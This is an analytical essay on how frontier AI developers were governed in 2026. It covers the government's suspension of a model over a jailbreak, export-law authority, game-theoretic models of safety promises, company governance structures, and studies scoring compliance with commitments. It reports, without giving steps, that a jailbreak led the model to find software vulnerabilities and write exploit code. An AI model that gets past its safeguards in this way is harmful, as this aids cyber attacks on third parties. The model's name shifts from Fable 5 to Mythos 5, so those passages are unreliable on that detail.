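Lack of information was a smaller problem in these cases than one might expect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets it measure what the model itself can do.

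Officials had also seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. But no one had an agreed way to judge the seriousness of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit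 code.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers ended up less alarmed than their department had been.

The public knew much less. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Outsiders in general have no reliable way to check developers' safety claims, as Brundage and co-authors from more than two dozen organisations argue (2026). Classified benchmarks may well close this information gap for the NSA but leave it just as wide for Congress, customers and foreign governments.

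### Whether the law allowed it

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which rarely affects how Americans use software. It sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that covers goods that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

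The main legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", but only if the technology itself is released. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users send prompts and get answers but never see the weights or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have had little purpose if the bureau already had that power.

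The government has two plausible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a practice called distillation, so access may eventually give away the technology. The *Review* argues that this reply fails because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing the program with a foreign national as a deemed export. The second comes from Rozenshtein (2026), who suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that individual answers could qualify as controlled technology if they contain information needed to use a hacking tool. That argument is stronger, but it supports blocking dangerous answers and does not obviously justify barring every foreigner from the whole model. It is also hard to see why the provision about Chinese and Russian military intelligence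 would justify cutting off a user in Canada.

This is close to Marchant's account of static laws. The export rules' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, when it cannot have meant anything like Fable.

The export controls took Fable 5 offline even though the government's authority to impose them was doubtful, and no court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In Anthropic's separate fight over its "supply chain risk" label, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's justification, "The record is slim." But the government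 had imposed that label in February and March, and a court that takes months to rule offers little protection against an order that lasts 18 days.

### Who did the testing

The executive order came with no new money. It is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it directs officials to look for existing grants they could redirect and to widen a hiring scheme for cyber security specialists. In 2024 Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million, while Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its own institute. By comparison, OpenAI says it used over 700,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips to search GPT-5.6 automatically for jailbreaks. At a rough commercial rate of one or two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to around $1 million for one kind of test on one family of models.

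The companies filled some of the gap themselves. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions during the GPT-5.6 tests. After the suspension, Anthropic promised government testers early access, staff to work alongside them and "a significant compute allocation" for their research. Such help makes testing possible sooner and is probably better than no testing. But the government then depends on a company's staff and computing power to judge that company's product, and the company could cut back its help after an unwelcome result.

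Still, CAISI seems to have done useful work. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had good reason to be polite, but the tests did take less than two weeks from the start of the preview. Testing models from several developers at once would be harder, and in November three developers released flagship models within ten days.

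The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, is also short of resources. It wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that assessing models is CAISI's job.

### Willing to intervene, reluctant to make rules

*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that President Trump cancelled a first signing of the order on 21 May, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead in AI. Three weeks later his administration forced one of the country's most capable models off the market. In June, then, the executive branch was quite willing to intervene against a particular company but much less willing to write general rules that would also bind the government, so "lack of will" describes it poorly.

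Officials' later remarks fit this reading. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had not needed permission to release GPT-5.6 and that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the arrangement as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls, which seems about right. The NSA reportedly made a similarly informal request that two developers pause cryptography research.

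Informality has advantages when a model may be dangerous and the facts change daily. Commerce got Fable 5 withdrawn within hours, three days after its release, and could reverse its decision in under three weeks. In Collingridge's terms, this was an easy correction. It was possible only because Fable 5 is a closed model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Commerce could not have recalled them with a letter.

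Nobody outside the government could tell what the rule was. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), including what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what would get the controls lifted and who would decide. A regulator would ordinarily have published most of those answers before acting. The letter of 26 June that partly restored Mythos 5 explained little more. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it credited Anthropic with a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate.

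Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that the law did not require one for this kind of letter. OpenAI had even less to challenge, since there was no official decision. The executive order would not have helped either company, because it expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

The policy also harmed people it was supposed to protect, because security teams in allied countries lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, concluded that allied governments which build their operations on American models are at Washington's mercy.

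### Too early to regulate, or too late because of lobbying

Many people accept that the process was poor and still think a statute would be worse. One reason, Collingridge's, is that legislators would be guessing. At the end of June, Anthropic and several partners were only starting to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a technique adds, across how many tasks, how easily an attacker could use it and how hard it is to find. Legislators passing a law in the spring would not have had even a draft of this scale. Thresholds also go out of date quickly. In June OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below its Critical level for cyber security, and by November it had a model above that level.

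Another reason is capture, where an industry ends up controlling its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Some evidence supports that worry here. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, on 2 June, the same day as the executive order. Khan (2026), in a close reading of the blueprint with the same title, notes that Altman met congressional leaders that week. Anthropic hopes the severity scale it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google will become a basis for industry-wide rules. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power and supplied the report that led to the suspension. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, written from a free-market position, asks whether the government will now have a kill switch for any laboratory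 whenever somebody reports a vulnerability.

A 30-day review would use up a small part of the American lead over China, which IAPS's *After Mythos* puts at roughly seven to eight months, and less still if developers prepared for it while finishing the model. In response to the argument that reviews would hand China the lead, Lawfare reports that China already requires a security assessment and registration before a public AI service launches, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025.

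Critics of the companies argue that the law is late partly because developers helped delay it. In 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" by default under the AI Act, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI's declared spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to *MIT Technology Review*. In 2025 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the *Financial Times* reported. That August a new political fund, Leading the Future, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

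This is good evidence that companies tried to slow or soften regulation, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1. The industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Congress is slow on many subjects in which technology companies have no stake, so some of the delay would surely have happened anyway.

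The worry about acting too early is strongest for laws that fix technical thresholds. It is much weaker for a law that settles who may suspend a model, on what written findings, for how long, and where the company or its customers can appeal. Legislators can decide all of that without predicting the next model. Rozenshtein and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) both want Congress to set such a framework. Anthropic, the company that lost most from the June order, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The administration could have adopted some of these protections without Congress by publishing its criteria and giving written reasons in June. No developer is known to have lobbied against those steps.

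## What makes a company's promise credible

Until Congress passes such a law, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developers promise. The idea of a credible commitment, one that should hold even when breaking it would be advantageous, owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he illustrated it with a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will identify him to the police. The victim promises silence and may well mean it, but both men know that once he is free he will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggests that the victim confess a guilty secret. Because the kidnapper could then expose him in return, the victim would have a reason to keep quiet, which makes his promise credible.

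Sincerity is not enough to make a company's promise credible. Suppose that in January a developer sincerely promises to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold until new safeguards are ready. In September a model crosses it, the safeguards need four more months, and a rival is about to release something just as capable. The directors now have a strong reason to conclude that they drew the threshold in the wrong place, and they may even be right. The promise's credibility therefore depends less on whether the developer's leaders were honest in January than on what they would lose by breaking it in September. Even a cynical company would keep its promise if it stood to lose more than it gained by breaking it.

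### Two developers and one promise

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to finish a set of safety tests before every release. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units of profit.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If company B keeps its promise, company A earns 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A earns 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. A earns more by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In a single round, both break their promises and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

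The result can change if A and B play repeatedly. Suppose each keeps its promise until the other breaks theirs, then breaks its own in every later round. Let δ be the weight that a company gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. The weight is low if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the promise forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it now brings 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is worth at least as much as breaking it when δ is 0.5 or more. When δ is 0.8, for example, keeping it is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9.

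Developers release models several times a year, so a reasonably patient company should easily exceed the 0.5 threshold. That does not guarantee a good outcome, because it is also stable for both companies to break their promises permanently. A company that expects its rival to break its promise only loses by keeping its own. The punishment is also odd, because B retaliates against A by skipping its own safety tests, which leaves the public with untested models from both.

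### Hidden breaches, outsiders and decisive leads

The figure of 0.5 assumes that B notices every breach. If B notices each one only with probability q, the weight needed rises to 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.83 when q is 0.2. Low odds of detection are realistic because safety tests happen inside the company, and a developer that loses customers cannot easily tell whether its rival skipped the tests or built a better model.

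A different problem arises when a third developer has promised nothing and will cut corners regardless. In every round, A gets 0 against this rival by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it. Threats cannot help, because the rival has no cooperation to lose. Anthropic gave essentially this reason in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, replied that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push for stronger regulation, and that it seemed to be doing less than that logic required. This is a good reply, because a company that would lose too much by keeping a promise alone can still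 campaign for a rule that binds everyone.

If a company gains a decisive lead, there is no next round in which others can retaliate. Suppose a company would normally give the next round a weight of 0.9, but thinks there is a 50% chance that this release will settle the race for good. The weight falls to 0.45, and the company does better by breaking its promise. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic writes of an era in which AI exerts "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" on human affairs, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. A developer that believes its own forecasts of this kind has less to fear from later retaliation than an ordinary manufacturer.

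Companies may also not see a dilemma at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe choice yields more in every round, and two players who both choose it earn more per round than two careful ones. Only the growing risk of disaster can make caution the better choice. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect a payoff of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual caution is therefore better for them only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Executives who privately put the risk at 5% would not see much loss to themselves in a general breakdown of safety promises.

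### How large a sanction must be

Where retaliation by rivals is too weak to deter a company from breaking its promise, a penalty might be enough. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime leads to a rule for a company that cares only about expected profit. A sanction deters the company if p × S ≥ g, where p is the chance of detection, S is the sanction and g is the gain from breaking the promise. If skipping a test brings in $200 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the sanction must be at least $1 billion. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would cut the necessary sanction to $400 million, so better monitoring can substitute for harsher punishment.

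The probability p has to account for every step of enforcement, not only detecting the breach. If a promise is vague, a company may escape the sanction even when the facts are clear.

A billion dollars is also small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), or roughly $1 billion every eight days. If a hurried release brought in an extra half-month of revenue, about $1.8 billion before costs, the sanction would have to be around $9 billion to deter it at the same odds of detection. If a company thinks winning the race is worth almost anything, no penalty it could pay would be enough.

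### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus "enmity", so at full enmity it is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe victory.

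More teams and more enmity both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In one case, capability ranges from 0 to 1, enmity is at its maximum, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two teams then each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With three teams, the safety level falls to a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

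The surprising result concerns information. Solving the model for two teams at full enmity, with capability now ranging from 0 to 2, gives these averages:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Its own and its rival's capability | 42% |

A team that does not know how it compares with its rival has little reason to risk ruining its own victory for slightly better odds of winning. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up. When both teams know the standings, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little in a close race. In *Racing to the precipice*, knowing a rival's strength as well as one's own can reduce the danger, although the abstract states as a general result that danger increases the more the teams know. With half the enmity and half the range of capability,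 the risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own strength and 42% when it knows both. The risk is lowest when the teams know neither.

This only seems to conflict with the repeated game, where promises fail because rivals see too little, since the two models concern different facts. To sustain a promise, developers need to see whether the others are taking precautions, but the race becomes more dangerous when they learn how close the others are to winning. An ideal inspector would therefore report that a company had done its safety tests, but not its scores. In practice, the scores are already largely public, because developers publish test results with every release.

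The model also makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that every precaution slows a developer down. Some precautions, such as protecting model weights, may preserve a lead. The model is best read as a warning about the direction of the incentives, and its percentages are not forecasts.

### Costly signals and outside checks

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may mean it, but a company that intended to bend could have published the same sentence just as easily.

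A costly signal is an action that would not be worth taking for someone who lacked the quality it is supposed to show. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if the student had learned nothing useful. Anthropic's founders have sent one such signal by pledging to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The pledge was worth nearly $120 billion at the offer price, judging by the figures in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It is fairly good evidence that personal wealth is not the founders' main motive, but weaker evidence about safety promises, because the charities will receive more if the shares go up.

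In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, which are incurred up front whatever one does later, and tying hands, which creates costs only if one goes back on one's word. The founders' donation is mostly a sunk cost, since they would owe it whether or not Anthropic kept a particular safety promise. A developer could tie its hands by placing $1 billion with an independent panel that would give the money away if it found a breach. This would also meet the sanction rule in the $200 million example, provided that the panel could detect one breach in five.

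Anthropic has warned investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Shareholders who bought after reading that will find it harder to complain if the company delays a model. But the warning imposes no penalty on Anthropic if it releases the model on time.

Outside verification makes broken promises more likely to be detected, and in theory it could be very powerful. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of a "program equilibrium", in which each player commits to a computer program and the others read its code before they act. A program that cooperates only with programs like itself can then make cooperation rational even if the players interact only once. This can fail if the others cannot inspect the code fully or if its owner can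 change it afterwards. Both problems apply to AI developers, because an evaluator sees a model for a few weeks and the developer can change the model or its safeguards the day after the evaluation ends.

Sofi explains that Anthropic's current safety framework provides for outside expert review in high-risk cases and for a safety roadmap on which the company publicly grades itself. The review is more valuable, but no outsider can insist on seeing everything. For example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and expert inspectors, but it cannot make a developer hand over its test results on nerve agents.

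### Who can overrule the managers

Schelling observed that a negotiator can strengthen his position by sending an agent whose incentives differ from his own. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried something similar by giving power over the company to a body that is supposed to put the mission ahead of profit.

Both are public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to La Nación how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have breached their duties by refusing so high a price, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors other than price. The form therefore mostly allows directors to put safety first,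 without obliging them to keep any particular safety promise.

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has five trustees' seats, one of them vacant in October 2026, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single "Class T" share, which carries no right to profits and exists to elect directors. News reports usually say that it elects a majority of the board. On paper that is right, but the details in La Nación make the majority look fragile. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who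 is a founder and the chief executive's sister, will sit on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to replace directors and hope that they acted. The pseudonymous loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust does get advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives it a chance to act before harm is done. Critics had argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, but presumed the trust agreement contained one. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October.

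The founders' power is more secure. A company owned by the seven of them holds one "Class F" share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything the trust does not decide (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, investors who want faster releases cannot outvote the founders. That removes one source of pressure to break promises, but it also leaves the founders free to change their minds. Of the two arrangements, only the trust could constrain them, and it was already in place when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

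OpenAI's structure is stronger in law than Anthropic's. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. As a condition of the company's 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also required directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors may balance safety against returns. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed earlier versions of OpenAI's restructuring, called the attorneys general's requirement critical. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the business to reduce a risk and, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, can also order a halt.

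The Foundation is less independent than these powers suggest. Its directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee, and the business's chief executive, Sam Altman, is one of them. The Foundation's stake in the business was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), and it will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation target. Because the Foundation has so much to gain from the company's growth, it may be slow to stop a profitable release.

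Legal control can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had full authority over the company, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The board's stated complaint was about his candour and no safety promise was at stake, so the case is not a direct test of whether a board can enforce one. But it is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's trustees could impose a very unpopular pause by replacing three directors.

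### Reputation, staff and customers

Defenders of the companies can reply that these mechanisms matter less than they seem to, because the market already punishes companies that get a reputation for breaking promises. Businesses and governments share their secrets only with developers they trust. Skilled researchers are scarce, many care about safety, and they can find another job within days. A listed company also has to answer investors' questions. Gadinis thinks this incentive for transparency may prove as powerful as anything in Anthropic's charter.

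Staff have probably imposed the largest penalty so far. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, partly over disagreements about safety, and built one of its strongest competitors. Few fines would have cost OpenAI as much. But their departure also added a team to the race, which increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Employees do not always side with caution, as OpenAI's board found in 2023, and those who hold shares could lose money if a release is delayed.

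The evidence from customers is less encouraging. By Moran's figures, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier, although the company had withdrawn its best-known safety pledge in February. Investors then paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Any punishment for withdrawing the pledge was too small to see. This does not prove that customers were indifferent, since sales might have grown even faster if Anthropic had kept the pledge, and some buyers may have accepted its public explanation.

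Reputation works well when the buyer suffers from a broken promise, as with an airline that skimps on maintenance. But a bank that uses Claude to write software loses nothing when Anthropic relaxes a safeguard against biological weapons, and may even find the product more convenient. Most of the people at risk buy nothing from the company, so they have no business to withdraw. *Conditional Recall*, drawing on work by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, adds that reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players. Customers cannot monitor a developer's internal tests, and it is hard to say how patient the developers are. The listing brought Anthropic roughly $79 billion in cash, which should make it easier to wait. But it also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times, about twenty times its annual revenue at the average rate of those nine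 months. Its sales are growing fast enough that this may be manageable, but a company with such large bills cannot easily pause for a year.

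## How far companies have kept their commitments, as measured from outside

Rivals, customers and regulators can punish a broken promise only if they notice it, and outsiders rarely see the conduct that determines whether a company has complied. For example, a company that promised to watch for employees who might steal model weights may mention a monitoring programme on its website, require one in its written policy, or actually run one. A study that establishes one of these facts does not establish the others. Most published scores measure what companies disclose or what their policies say, and only a few measure what companies or their models do.

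### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of disclosure. It covers all sixteen companies that accepted the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The study breaks the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the original wording, and gives a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents show it has met. It excludes leaks, journalism, outside tests and anything published after 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

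One indicator is based on the promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program". Only Anthropic earned this point, because its security standard mentions an insider risk programme. OpenAI and Microsoft earned the other two points for weight security by describing a secure environment for the weights and controls on who could reach them.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the paper in the proceedings of the AIES conference on AI and ethics. The abstract of that text gives 54%, and other versions give 52% or 53%, which makes no difference to the argument. Weight security did worst, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The results section also prints 22.9% for this commitment, but only 17% fits the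 company scores it reports.)

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, scored 74% on average, and the other companies 41%. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a company could earn up to two points for sharing information just by being a member, worth about 7 percentage points. The rest probably reflects a real difference in what companies publish.

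High scores can also be misleading. The commitment on marking AI-made sounds and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make neither received the points anyway. Wang and colleagues explain in their appendix that Amazon earned the point for audio because its Nova models don't produce any.

### What a company's silence shows

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. It is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that comply are likely to say so. In a hypothetical example, 60% of companies keep a promise, and the other 40% break it and say nothing. If only 20% of the compliant companies disclose what they do, a silent company still has a 55% chance of having complied. If 95% of them disclose it, the chance falls to 7%.

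Low scores on security probably reflect limited disclosure more than missing safeguards. Microsoft earned no point for detecting insider threats, but it sells software for that purpose, so it would be surprising if it had no programme of its own. Companies also have a good reason to withhold details of how they protect their model weights, because those details could help a thief. The indicator on sharing information with governments requires public evidence of something companies do privately. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

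Wang and colleagues concede that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised disclosure, and that complete openness about security could undermine it. They reply that the companies made high-profile public promises, partly to earn public trust, and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could say more without much risk. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a web page that lists what it has done to meet each of its commitments.

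This is a good reason for companies to disclose more, since a thief learns very little from knowing only that a company monitors its staff. It gives much less reason to assume that a company has no security programme just because it hasn't published a web page about one.

A company's failure to disclose is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish something. The sixth commitment included publishing the company's safety evaluations, and in the score grid in the longer version by Wang and colleagues, only five of the sixteen companies receive that point: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even so, some of the other eleven may have broken no promise. Companies could withhold results that it would be irresponsible to publish, and they had promised reports only for new models more powerful than the existing frontier or, for the companies that signed in September,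 than their own best model.

The clearest breach concerns the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories had promised to publish by February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025), eight of the twenty companies had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.AI). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, lists only six companies without one, among them Mistral AI and Inflection AI. IBM and Samsung probably account for the difference, because both signed at Seoul but neither is among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI assessed. No study from 2026 appears to have checked each company against the other Seoul commitments, including the promise to stop if risks became intolerable.

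### How vague wording affects a score

The White House text commits companies to "protecting children" but does not specify from what, or how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Another scorer might reasonably have given Meta a zero, because the text provides no standard for deciding between the two scores.

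The two scorers agreed at first on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. Because companies earned about half of all the possible points, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Even with written criteria, then, the scorers' agreement was only roughly midway between chance and perfect.

Vaguely worded commitments are hard to break, which usually helps companies, but they also make compliance hard to prove. The commitments asked for rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. In 2024 Google, Microsoft and Meta all had such programmes, but these excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a programme with gaps like this arguably complied. Salesforce cited its reward programme as proof of compliance, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point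 because Salesforce did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

### Scores for the written policies

SaferAI avoided some of these difficulties by judging only what the safety frameworks promise. It scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

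Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

These figures measure companies against a benchmark that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* itself describes as aspirational. They don't show the share of promises kept, since no developer promised to meet the standards of a nuclear power station. A fairer comparison is with the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve. The gap between that score and the median is widest in governance, where copying would yield 75% and the median is 20%. Only Anthropic documents in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, and most of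 the others mention no such role, an omission that technical uncertainty does little to excuse.

SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 was scored generously. The study's score for Anthropic is out of date because Anthropic replaced the policy that was scored in February 2026.

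A company can score well for its written policy and still not follow it. The study gives the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

### Grades for companies and for the whole arrangement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gives each company a single grade covering disclosure, policy and conduct. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, research papers, news reports and an optional survey of the companies.

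Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

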